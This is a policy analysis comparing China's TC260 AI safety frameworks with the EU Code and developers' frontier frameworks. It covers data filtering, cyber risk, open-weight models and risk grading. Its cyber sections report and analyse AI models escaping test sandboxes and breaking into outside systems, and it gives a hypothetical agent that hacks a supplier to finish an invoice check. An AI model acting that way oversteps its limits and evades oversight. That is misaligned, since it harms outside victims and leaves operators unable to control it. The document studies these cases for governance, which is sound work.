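In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had added protections after training, and they performed about as well as the other models on unrelated subjects.

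Anthropic (2025) found a more modest effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It removed material about CBRN weapons from a model's training data. On tests of harmful knowledge, the model's advantage over random guessing fell by a third, with little damage to its other abilities. That reduction is useful, but it left much of the model's harmful knowledge in place.

Retrieval is the most serious objection to relying on filtered training data. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. TC260 names retrieval in the 2.0 entry, so by its own description of the risk, excluding training data can't be the whole remedy. A developer would also need to control what the model can look up, which it can't do when the model runs on someone else's computer.

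Better general ability can also make up for missing facts, as it does for model B in the invented example, so a filtered dataset doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Filtering can also hinder legitimate work, because doctors, vaccine researchers and chemical safety inspectors need some of the same knowledge that a terrorist might want. A narrow filter leaves dangerous material in, while a broad one makes the model worse at medicine and chemistry. TC260 doesn't define "sensitive data" in version 1.0, so two developers could both claim to follow the countermeasure after removing very different amounts of data.

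Some Chinese researchers are working on alternatives. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes papers on safer models for protein research and on unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge after training. Unlearning would help a developer that finds harmful material in its dataset only after training. But the models with protections added after training did worse in *Deep Ignorance*, so a developer that relies on unlearning should test whether a user can reverse it.

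The evidence supports excluding the most dangerous material from the training data, particularly before an open-weight release, and then still measuring uplift. The tests should include a version of the model with search tools, since filtering is least effective in that setup. Filtering records can show an assessor that a developer followed TC260's countermeasure, but the developer also needs uplift results to show that its model is below a Western threshold. Low uplift scores alone can't show that it followed the countermeasure, because they don't establish what was in the training data.

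## Matching cyber risk

The EU's Code of Practice has a single category for cyber risk, called cyber offence. The Chinese framework covers cyber risk in entry 3.2.2(c) of Framework 1.0, which includes cyber weapons, and in several other places.

### Attacks with AI, by AI and on AI

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. Three quite different things could go wrong:

- **An attack with AI.** A criminal uses a model to break into the hospital's network.
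- **An attack by AI.** The hospital's agent can't find a patient's record, so it breaks into another clinic's system to get it, although nobody asked it to.
- **An attack on AI.** An outsider corrupts the agent's stored memory, and it starts sending appointments to the wrong people.

Western documents usually classify attacks with AI as misuse, attacks by AI as loss of control, and attacks on AI as security risks, but TC260 divides them differently.

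| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 3.0 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With AI** | 3.2.1(d), cyberattacks; 3.2.2(c), cyber weapons | 2.2.3(a), spread of attack capabilities | Cyber offence |
| **By AI** | No clear entry; 3.2.4(c), uncontrollable AI, is the nearest | 2.2.3(c), autonomous attacks; 2.1.1(d), behaviour that departs from expectations | Mainly loss of control |
| **On AI** | Mainly 3.1.1(d) and (f), 3.1.2(b), 3.1.3(a) and (b) | Mainly 2.1.1(c), 2.1.3(d), 2.1.4(a) and (b), and parts of 2.2.1 | Security duties, outside the list of four risks |

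Each kind of attack needs its own evidence. A hacking test measures the skill that a criminal could get from a model. The model would need the same skill to carry out a serious attack itself, so a very low score is reassuring about both risks. A high score shows only that the model could attack, and testers would still have to observe what it does when nobody asks for an attack. The test does not measure how easily an outsider could trick or corrupt the model.

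### Cyber entries in versions 1.0 and 2.0

In entry 3.2.1(d) of version 1.0, TC260 warned that people could use AI to automate cyberattacks or make them more efficient. Its examples include finding software flaws, cracking passwords and sending phishing emails. Many of these are everyday crimes, whereas the cyber weapons in 3.2.2(c) could hit "a wide range of potential targets" and threaten national security. In both entries, TC260 assumed a person is behind the attack.

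Most entries on attacks against AI, such as model theft and data poisoning, are in the inherent family. A related entry, 3.2.1(e), is in the application family. It covers flaws that pass from a foundation model, a general model that other developers build on, into the products made from it.

The technical measures for cyberspace risks in version 1.0 would do little to protect victims of cyberattacks planned with AI. Section 4.2.1 has two such measures, one to keep outsiders from interfering with a running model and one to control its output of sensitive data. The more useful measure, 4.2.2(a), is under real-world risks, where TC260 proposed removing features that people might abuse and keeping services within a preset scope.

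Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models, whose safeguards an attacker could remove. Version 2.0 may have moved or dropped the reference to cyber weapons, since the passages of its weapons entry quoted by Sheehan and Singer and by Jiang don't mention them. Anyone mapping the categories would need to check the official text before carrying 3.2.2(c) over to 2.0 as a cyber entry.

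### Heading 2.2.3 in version 3.0

TC260 divided heading 2.2.3, on AI's impact on cybersecurity, into three entries.

Entry (a) covers the spread of attack capabilities. TC260 warns that an attacker can now tell AI in ordinary language to carry out a complex attack. Attackers might also build and distribute cyber weapons that operate by themselves. Attacks could then become larger, last longer and be harder to detect. This entry continues 3.2.1(d) from version 1.0, but the attacker now needs to do much less of the work.

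Chinese and Western scientists share this concern. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from a Tsinghua University AI institute, reports on a joint statement from an April 2026 meeting in London. The signatories warned that, if current trends continue, groups with limited technical ability and no state backing could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

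Entry (b) covers defences that fall behind. Conventional security tools often look for known patterns or apply fixed rules, and TC260 thinks AI attacks that adapt as they go could make this approach fail. It adds that uneven AI development could upset the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. The text doesn't specify whether the imbalance is between countries, between companies, or between attackers and defenders, so a mapping should leave that open.

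Entry (c) covers agents that are given a legitimate task but break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by themselves. TC260 warns that severe cases could lead to a widespread incident without any advance sign. This entry differs from (a) because the task is legitimate, so nobody involved needs to want an attack, and the person who set the task may not expect one.

In Box 2, below entry (c), TC260 explains why it considers this a present danger. Models have become better at reasoning about code and planning long tasks, while users give agents access to networks, programs and files. If controls are weak, a mistake in a model's reasoning can turn directly into a real action. TC260 says that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own, got past the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

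Box 1 also describes models that broke into real systems, so the same event can support both 2.1.1(d) and 2.2.3(c). Using it for both makes some sense, because the inherent entry, 2.1.1(d), concerns the model's tendency to break rules and the application entry, 2.2.3(c), concerns the resulting attack. But adding up the entries would count the event twice.

Box 2 also identifies three controls whose weakness makes autonomous attacks more likely: limits on the model's behaviour, isolation of the environment where it runs, and real-time monitoring. The framework's fifth principle adds a system of legal rules, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

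### Comparison with the EU's cyber offence risk

The Code defines cyber offence by what a model enables. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based on the Code, restates the category as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model contributes to the risk if it makes such attacks much easier for malicious actors to carry out or much more damaging.

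The Chinese entries on attacks with AI are broader than the EU category. If a thief uses a chatbot to write one phishing email and empties a shop's bank account, the case fits 3.2.1(d) in version 1.0 but is far too small for the Code. The 3.0 entry emphasises complex attacks but could include one against a single small company. No obvious case fits the EU category but falls outside the Chinese entries. A Chinese assessment can therefore be used for the EU category if the assessor looked at large, sophisticated attacks as well as ordinary crime.

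Attacks that an AI starts on its own are harder to classify. The EU definition of cyber offence "includes" help for malicious actors, so it doesn't strictly require a malicious actor, and a model that attacked a power grid unprompted might count. But the word "enabling" suggests that somebody else makes the attack. Loss of control fits better, because people have failed to direct the model reliably. A cautious signatory would assess such a case under both categories.

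Entry 2.2.3(c) and the EU's loss of control risk partly overlap. Both cover an agent that attacks many systems and can't be stopped by its operators. An agent that breaks into one website and stops when its owner tells it to fits only the Chinese entry, because the incident is too minor to be a systemic risk. The EU category also covers a model that resists shutdown but attacks nobody, which 2.2.3(c) does not.

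*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to model providers, which also matters for agents. If a travel company builds an agent on another firm's model and gives it far too much access, the Chinese entries on agents and autonomous attacks are relevant to the travel company. The Code's duties fall on the model provider, which must consider how others may use its model.

The EU deals with attacks on AI outside its list of four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the cyber and physical security of models as a duty under the AI Act, separate from assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A mapping limited to the four risks would wrongly mark the Chinese entries on attacks against AI as "absent".

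Even so, the match is partial. Security in METR's sample framework is largely about preventing theft of a model's weights, including by the developer's own staff. It applies only to models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from a weaker one. The Chinese entries have no such exemption and also cover poisoned data and backdoors. Including weaker models makes sense for harms other than theft, since a modest model that sorts hospital patients is hardly worth stealing but could still hurt people if someone corrupted it.

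### The developers' cyber categories

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all distinguish attacks that people carry out using AI from attacks that AI carries out itself, though Anthropic's policy has no category for the first kind.

| Developer | With AI | By AI | Counterpart to 2.2.3(b), lagging defences |
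|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Cyber offence | Loss of control | No category |
| **Google DeepMind** | Cyber | Machine-learning research and misalignment | No category |
| **Anthropic** | No category in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | No category |

Google DeepMind (2025) divided the thresholds in version 2.0 of its framework between misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. In the announcement of the third version, Flynn and colleagues also distinguish misuse from the risk of "undirected action" by a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, concentrates on misuse. Its report on managing cyber risk, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describes malicious actors who use AI to exploit known flaws or find new ways to attack.

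That division became harder to apply in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". It was both a loss of control, as "went rogue" in the headline implies, and a security breach, as OpenAI described it.

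OpenAI's response also crossed the usual boundary between risk categories, because a threshold for cyber ability helped to stop training after an attack that no user had requested. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI内部评估中模型利用零日漏洞突破沙箱引发网络安全新思考* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest runs of one type on hold for longer. According to the article, OpenAI did so because of the Hugging Face incident and because a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

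The same article describes how OpenAI shifted its focus from preventing misuse by users after release to protecting the company from its own models during training and testing. OpenAI's new requirements included stronger isolation, continuous security testing and monitoring of a model's reasoning during long tasks. These closely resemble the controls in Box 2. OpenAI and TC260 agree more on what to do about autonomous attacks than on which risk category to put them in.

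Entry 2.2.3(b), on lagging defences, has no equivalent among the developers' categories because it describes defenders' weakness rather than a model's ability. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raises the same concern, however, in an essay summarised by 虎嗅网. He argues that defenders have a limited time to find and repair old flaws with AI before attackers gain the same abilities. A developer could use this argument when deciding how widely to release a model, but it would have no threshold to report for 2.2.3(b).

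Chinese usage isn't uniform either. 国家安全部 (2026), China's Ministry of State Security, described the Hugging Face incident in a public warning and listed "autonomous attacks" among examples of out-of-control (*shikong*) behaviour. A month later, TC260 put such attacks under cybersecurity.

### An agent that breaks in to finish its task

Suppose a furniture company asks an agent to check last month's deliveries against its invoices. One supplier's records are missing, so the agent breaks into the supplier's server, copies them and completes the check. Nobody told it to attack anything, and the company discovers the break-in the next day.

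The agent caused the harm while the system was in use, and no person intended it. The mechanism was unauthorised access, and the immediate harm was a breach of the supplier's data.

| Scheme | Where the case belongs |
|---|---|
| **Framework 1.0** | No good match; 3.2.1(d) concerns people who use AI to attack, and 3.2.4(c) concerns AI that tries to seize control |
| **Framework 2.0** | Not the loss-of-control entry, since the agent made no bid for power |
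| **Framework 3.0** | 2.2.3(c) for the attack; 2.1.1(d) for the rule-breaking; also 2.2.1(a) if the company gave the agent excessive permissions |
| **EU Code** | Evidence for loss of control, and for cyber offence if the break-in took unusual skill; too small to be a systemic risk by itself |
| **OpenAI** | Loss of control; the skill is also evidence for cyber offence |
| **Google DeepMind 3.1** | Misalignment; the skill is also evidence for the cyber category |
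| **Anthropic 3.4** | A weak match with misaligned AI, because checking invoices is hardly a high-stakes setting |

If an employee had told the agent to get the records by any means, including a break-in, this would be an attack with AI. The main entry in 3.0 would be 2.2.3(a), and Western developers would call the case misuse. If the supplier's rival had hidden instructions in an invoice that the agent read, the case would begin as an attack on AI. It would fit the 3.0 entries on injection attacks and on outsiders who replace an agent's goal. Security measures against the theft of weights would be irrelevant, since nobody stole or altered the model. The supplier would suffer the same breach in all three cases, so to tell them apart the investigator needs the agent's instructions and everything it read, as well as the record of the break-in.

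### How an incident count would differ

The real cases from the summer of 2026 show how much a total depends on the category. 爱范儿's *大模型开始卷越狱了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, lists the following:

- **July:** OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.
- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models left test environments and attacked real organisations.
- **4 August:** OpenAI disclosed two more cases from tests run by outside firms, in which a model went beyond the test's limits.
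- **5 August:** News reports revealed that a Meta model had broken into a company's systems and altered them.
- **7 August:** The US company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had left its test environment.

The last case is different because Kimi K3 attacked no one. 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), a report from another Chinese technology site, explains that the model only looked up answers that were already public. There were eight cases in total, and different counting rules give very different results:

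| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Developers whose models were involved | 4 |
| Cases of a model getting past the limits of a test, which fit 2.1.1(d) | 8 |
| Cases with a reported attack on an outside system, which fit 2.2.3(c) | At least 5 |
| Cases in both Chinese entries, added together | At least 13 |
| Cases in which a malicious person used the model to attack | 0 |

Given the same eight cases, a European official who counted only misuse could report no incidents, while a Chinese official who added the two entries could report at least 13.

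Counting victims would give yet another number, because one event can have several victims and the total can rise weeks later without a new attack. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity response team, reports that the July incident affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first said.

爱范儿 also describes an April case in which an Anthropic model left its test environment after a researcher had told it to try. That shows the model was able to leave, but it isn't evidence that the model breaks rules unprompted. Most of the summer cases came from hacking tests, so the models had been asked to attack something, though not the systems they reached. OpenAI had also relaxed some safeguards to measure its models' full ability. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of how an ordinary office agent would behave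 than the totals suggest.

A rate would be more informative than a total. Anthropic found its three cases in a review of more than 140,000 cybersecurity tests, or fewer than one in 46,000. A company that reviewed a hundred tests and found no cases would have a lower total but much less reason for confidence.

The cause of some cases is also disputed. Frontier Security blamed both a gap in the test environment and Kimi K3's lack of safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, which makes the testing software, called the claims about the software inaccurate and said users must configure it for their own needs. If the configuration was at fault, the case might also belong under 2.1.4(b), where TC260 lists badly configured components, but the model's behaviour would still fit 2.1.1(d).

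The EU's rules for reporting serious incidents have a higher threshold than any of these counts. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The break-in at the furniture supplier might qualify as a serious breach, depending on what the agent took, but Kimi K3's search for public answers probably wouldn't.

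These differences now matter for reporting between governments. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi produced a new channel for reporting AI incidents. If one side reports only attacks and the other reports every escape from a test, their totals won't be comparable. A usable report would state what the model was asked to do, whether it attacked an outside system, how many organisations it affected, and how many tests the developer had reviewed.

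## Categories that one side has and the other lacks

The Chinese framework covers banned political content, chip embargoes, unemployment and overloaded power grids. None of the five Western developers compared earlier has a threshold for any of these risks, though a developer's usage policy, the AI Act or another European law might cover them.

### Illegal content and ideological security

In entry 3.2.1(a) of Framework 1.0, TC260 warns that AI-generated content can spread false information and discrimination, leak private data and infringe people's rights. It lists "ideological security" as at stake, along with national security and citizens' lives and property. In the inherent-risk family of Framework 3.0, TC260 treats illegal output as the result of other problems, which might be an attacker's hidden instructions (2.1.1(c)) or bad training data (2.1.3(a)).

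TC260 doesn't define ideological security in the 1.0 entry, but other Chinese documents give a better idea of what developers have to block. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng et al., 2024) compares AI rules in China, the EU and the United States with companies' policies. It describes a Chinese technical document that lists 31 risks in training data and output, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. It also reports that Chinese companies' policies ban "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", and it calls the official pressure behind some of these bans censorship.

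The EU also has rules on illegal content. The Code lists it as a possible further systemic risk, the AI Act bans nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the spread of illegal content. The Chinese and EU categories overlap only in part. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in both places, but an essay calling for an end to one-party rule is lawful in the EU. A developer that wants to reuse a Chinese content test in the EU therefore needs the results broken down by subject.

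Ideological security has no counterpart in the AI Act or the Code. The closest European idea is protecting democracy, which doesn't require anyone to accept an official ideology.

### Export controls, jobs and resources

In entry 2.1.4(c) of version 3.0, TC260 accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut the global AI supply chain. Version 1.0 has a similar entry about chips, software and tools. TC260 has since added services, which might include cloud computing or access to a foreign model.

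This supply-chain risk is an odd fit among the inherent risks, because the harm comes from a foreign government's policy and the AI system itself may have no defect. The countermeasure in version 1.0, entry 4.1.3(d), asks developers to consider the security of their chips and software and to repair flaws. Repairs can help with a faulty chip, but they don't help when the policy prevents chips from being delivered.

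The AI Act has no such category. "Economic security" is on the Code's list of candidate risks, but a systemic risk has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a chip embargo doesn't. The EU deals with chip shortages in its Chips Act of 2023, an industrial policy law. A European official could accept that losing supplies is dangerous without accepting TC260's view of who is to blame. China also has AI export controls, and a foreign company that lost access to a Chinese model because of them would suffer the same kind of harm.

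Version 2.0 includes the explicit warning about demand for labour that Sheehan and Singer noted, but some of its wording on jobs is almost the same as in 1.0. The passage that China Daily (2025) translates is still about changing "conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education".

The AI Act protects workers mainly from unfair treatment by AI. If a bank uses AI to choose which 300 of its 1,000 call-centre staff to dismiss, that use is high-risk under Annex III. If it replaces all 1,000 with a chatbot, the employment rules in Annex III don't apply, although more people lose their jobs. The second case fits the Chinese entry much better than the first does.

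Framework 2.0 also covers the strain AI places on resources such as energy and land. The AI Act addresses a small part of this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy use. If data centres took over farmland and left a town short of electricity, Framework 2.0 would cover both effects, while the Act's documentation might contain only an energy figure for each model.

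| Chinese entry | The five frontier safety frameworks | AI Act and Code | Elsewhere in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illegal content** | Only where it overlaps with weapons or hacking | Partly covered | Digital Services Act; national criminal law |
| **Ideological security** | Absent | Absent | No close counterpart |
| **Supply cut-offs** | Absent | Absent | Chips Act |
| **Lost demand for labour** | Absent | Absent for job losses; high-risk rules cover the treatment of workers | Rules on consulting staff before mass redundancies |
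| **Energy and land** | Absent | Energy documentation; the environment is a candidate systemic risk | Energy reporting by large data centres; national planning law |

Some Western work on AI safety covers a wider range of risks than the frontier safety frameworks do. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), for example, has chapters on worker safety and environmental safety, with sections on mining, energy use and carbon emissions. Its chapter on workers covers people who work beside robots, label data or moderate content, which is closer to the AI Act's treatment of working conditions than to TC260's concern with the number of jobs.

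### Cognitive warfare and harmful manipulation

"Cognitive warfare", entry 3.2.3(b) in Framework 1.0, seems to be the natural counterpart to the EU's harmful manipulation. Both concern using AI to change what people believe. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation, in the chapter the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs.

| | Cognitive warfare, Framework 1.0 | Harmful manipulation, EU Code |
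|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Not named; interference in "other countries" suggests a state or a group working for one | Anyone who uses the model for this purpose |
| **Intended?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Mechanism** | Fake news, images, audio and video; extremist content; social media bots | Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting |
| **Who is harmed** | States, and the public whose values the campaign shapes | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
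| **What the category protects** | Mainly sovereignty, social systems and social order | Democratic processes and fundamental rights |

The Chinese and EU categories overlap only in part. Both cover a foreign agency that floods a country with AI-written posts before an election. If a small extremist group uses AI to make propaganda for a few hundred followers, only the Chinese category applies, because the campaign is too small to be a systemic risk. A lobbyist who uses a model to deceive a finance minister over weeks of private messages is clearly covered only by the EU category, because the target is a high-stakes decision-maker and no foreign power, fake news or bots are involved.

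A government's use of AI bots on its own citizens is harder to map. The Code's definition makes no exception for governments, so it covers such a campaign if it is large enough. The Chinese entry is mostly about interference in other countries, but its sentence on bots that shape "public values" doesn't specify who runs them, so a mapping should leave open whether the entry covers this case.

Other Chinese rules show more clearly that the authorities are protecting social stability. Zeng and colleagues found that AI systems "capable of mobilizing public opinion and guiding social consciousness" need an ethics review. Unlike the EU category, which depends on distortion, that wording doesn't require deception, so an app that organised people with accurate information might also need a review.

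TC260 protects individuals as well as the state. Under the same cognitive heading, version 1.0 has an entry on information cocoons, which harm the individual user. One of the countermeasures, 4.2.3(b), calls for strict measures against AI that profiles people's identity, preferences and "personal mindset". Profiling makes personalised targeting possible, so this countermeasure is closer to the EU's concern than the entry on cognitive warfare is. A mapping of harmful manipulation needs to include both entries and the countermeasure.

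Google DeepMind's category differs more from the Chinese one than the Code's does. In announcing it, Flynn and colleagues described a model that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". The deceived minister might fit if the lobbyist had the model write to him directly. A thousand bots posting the same fake photograph would fit poorly, because the people who see it never interact with the model.

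### Open-weight models

Since Framework 2.0, TC260 has treated open-weight models as a distinct source of hazards. It usually calls them "open-source", although a developer may publish the weights and keep the training data secret.

In entry 2.1.1(b) of 3.0, TC260 compares the safety mechanisms of open and closed models, and finds weaknesses in both:

| | Closed models | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
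| **Control of the safeguards** | The vendor alone designs them, and users can't adjust them | Others may remove, weaken or bypass them |
| **Outside checks** | The rules are opaque and hard to audit | No weakness named |
| **Judging the situation** | The mechanism may not distinguish well between situations | No weakness named |
| **Repairs** | No weakness named | Nobody can update every copy |

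TC260 doesn't rank open and closed models against each other. It lists some weaknesses of closed models that a Western safety team might not count as safety problems. For example, if a closed model refuses to tell a doctor at a poison clinic what dose is toxic, the doctor can't change the model's safety settings. TC260 treats that inflexibility as a flaw in the safety mechanism, whereas the vendor might see it as the mechanism working cautiously.

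The Code has no risk category for open-weight models. It lists a model's release and distribution strategy as a source of systemic risk, along with other affordances and contextual factors. The release strategy can increase or reduce any of the four specified risks, so signatories must consider it in each assessment.

In a hypothetical case, a developer offers a model through its website, and in tests it refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with a serious cyberattack. The developer also publishes the weights. A user downloads them and, for a small sum, retrains the model to refuse only 5 of the same requests. The retrained copy contains the same information about hacking as the original, but an attacker can get far more of it.

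Under 3.0, an assessor can record the published version under 2.1.1(b) as soon as the weights are public, even without a test result. Under the Code, the developer would use the lower refusal figure to assess cyber offence, then consider how publication affects the other three risks. If the model could only translate menus, 2.1.1(b) would still apply because users could still remove its safeguards, but there would be almost no cyber offence risk to assess. The Code probably wouldn't cover such a weak model.

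As with hallucination, the Chinese side treats open-weight models as a hazard, while the European side treats them as a source of several risks. Marking them "absent" in a mapping would therefore be misleading, and marking them "equivalent" would be worse.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Code, a signatory that publishes a model's weights no longer has to protect them from theft, but it must still assess the four risks.

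China names open models as a hazard but hasn't stopped their release. Moonshot published Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The next day, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source" but also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.2 as an unacceptable risk.

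That conclusion is about costs and benefits, so it doesn't show that officials thought the models harmless. The same article notes that open release has put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes further benefits for China's chip industry and for the spread of its technical standards. It suggests that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for these models. If the tiers depended on how dangerous a model is, the Chinese approach would move closer to the Code's.

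Version 3.0 also puts some responsibility on the people who download models. In the CCTV News interview, the presenter said that it sets out prohibited acts for downloading and using open-source models. The Code's duties fall on the provider, so a company that only downloads a model could find relevant guidance in the Chinese framework but not in the Code.

### Fundamental rights and lawful rights

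One of the EU's five broad types of systemic risk is harm to the fundamental rights in its Charter, such as privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework refers to the "legitimate rights and interests" of various holders, including citizens, companies and other organisations. The opening principle of version 3.0 also refers to the public's lawful rights and interests.

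The Chinese adjective *hefa* (合法) means "lawful", so the phrase refers to the rights that the law grants. The Charter also limits what EU lawmakers may do. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecom companies store records of their customers' communications, because it interfered too much with privacy. If a statute authorised an AI surveillance system, an assessor using the Chinese wording would have little reason to record a violation, while a European assessor would still have to ask whether the statute itself breached the Charter.

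In practice, the two lists cover many of the same protections. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 calls for users to have the rights "to control, to be informed, and to choose" when a developer handles their data. Entry 3.2.4(a) describes AI that analyses people's behaviour, social status and personality, then labels groups and treats them worse. This is close to social scoring, which the EU bans. Here the two texts differ more in legal force than in subject, since TC260 only recommends safeguards.

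The larger gap concerns harm caused by the state. The AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and treats many uses of AI in courts, policing and border control as high-risk. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply, public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most such systems. None of the 26 risk entries in version 1.0 of China's framework names the police, courts or border guards as a possible cause of harm, though the entries do mention government staff as people who might leak secrets by entering them into a chatbot.

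Unlike China's framework, the EU AI Act contains little about defending the state. It excludes systems used only for national security, which the EU's treaties leave to member states. Judging how much European governments care about it therefore requires looking at national law as well.

Shared vocabulary can hide these differences. China Daily quotes an expert who says that version 2.0 of the framework brought China closer to international norms, including the idea of "trustworthy AI", which the EU's AI Act also promotes. The phrase doesn't specify whose rights count or whether those rights limit the government.

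### An earlier comparison of the three systems

Zeng and colleagues earlier tried to compare Chinese, European and American risk categories systematically. They used eight government documents: the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act, a 2023 US executive order on AI, and five Chinese texts on subjects such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. They also used 16 policies from nine companies, mostly lists of what users may not do with a model.

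The researchers read every line by hand and wrote down each risk it named. They didn't use language models for this because a model might invent a risk. Then they merged risks that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a professional's review, while Google banned the unlicensed practice of professions. They counted the overlap as shared risks, but kept accounting and government services separate because only Google mentioned them.

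This produced 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then 4. They compared governments at the level of the 45:

| | Categories covered, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| **EU** | 23, of which 7 have mandatory requirements in the AI Act |
| **China** | 23 |
| **United States** | 20 in the chart, 16 in the text |
| **Shared by all three** | 7 by the study's count, though its text lists 10 |

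China and the EU each cover 23 of the 45 categories, but their lists could have as few as one category in common. If the three governments share seven categories, that is 30% of the EU's total, and if they share ten, it is 43%. The ten include privacy violations, discrimination, automated decisions and unfair market practices. "Disrupting social order" appears only in the Chinese rules, which supports the finding that ideological security has no European counterpart.

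The total of 314 risks is sensitive to how the researchers divided two subjects, discrimination and privacy. They made 60 of the risks by combining discriminatory acts with 20 protected characteristics, such as age and religion, and another 72 by combining privacy violations with types of data. Together these are 42% of the total.

The companies' policies overlapped less on specific risks than on broader categories. Harassment was one of the few categories in every policy, but no policy covered more than six of its 11 specific risks.

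The researchers also found that DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the categories in China's rules on generative AI. Chinese companies' lists seem to follow Chinese law, much as OpenAI's newer framework follows the EU Code.

Several of the study's findings are now out of date because it came out in June 2024, three months before Framework 1.0 and about a year before the Code. It also left out frontier safety policies because they guide a company's decision to release a model rather than prohibit particular uses. This helps explain why CBRN weapons aren't among the shared categories, although TC260 and the EU now both list most of them.

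Harm to workers from AI has shifted from a US category to a Chinese one. In 2024, the US executive order was the only government or company policy that covered it, including "harmful labor-force disruptions". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that September TC260 added a warning about demand for labour to China's framework. Only Stability AI's company policy covered non-consensual nudity, and the EU has since banned apps that produce it.

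*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a test for AI models, still uses the old categories, with the same 314 risks. A good score may be useful evidence on harassment or privacy, but it can't show whether a developer would lose its chip supply or overload the local power grid, because neither depends on how a model answers a prompt.

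## Comparing how severe a risk must be

Two schemes can list the same danger but differ on when someone has to act on it. TC260 and OpenAI both list cyberattacks, for example. If a coding assistant with millions of users keeps leaking a few passwords, a Chinese assessor has a reason to give it a high risk grade because so many people depend on it. OpenAI's thresholds depend on how much the underlying model could help with a major attack, and a leaky assistant may be far below them.

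### The Chinese five-level scale

In Framework 1.0, TC260 named risks without ranking them. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk and sets rules for each level. According to SESEC, TC260 introduced the idea of grading AI systems in 1.0 but didn't add a scale until 2.0.

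An assessor grades an application by three factors:

- **Application scenario.** An invented fact does more harm in a hospital than in a quiz game.
- **Level of intelligence.** An agent that pays invoices by itself can lose more money before anyone notices than one that only drafts them.
- **Scale of use.** The same fault hurts more people if more people use the product.

SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Other English accounts use "general" for the second level and "relatively serious" for the third, so readers could easily mistake these translations of the same scale for two different scales.

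The names of the top four levels on TC260's scale resemble the classes Chinese law uses for accidents. Under a 2007 regulation on workplace accidents, the top class starts at 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or direct losses of 100 million yuan. Applying these figures to AI would be a mistake unless a text adopts them, because the regulation classifies accidents that have already happened, while TC260's scale grades what an application might do.

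Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and sets out its grading principles in Appendix 1. The list of factors ends with the Chinese word *deng* (等), which can mean "and so on", so an assessor may be free to consider others. TC260 says in the same principle that countermeasures should follow from the grade. CCTV News reported that 3.0 puts more weight on this link than the earlier versions did.

### The draft grading standard of July 2026

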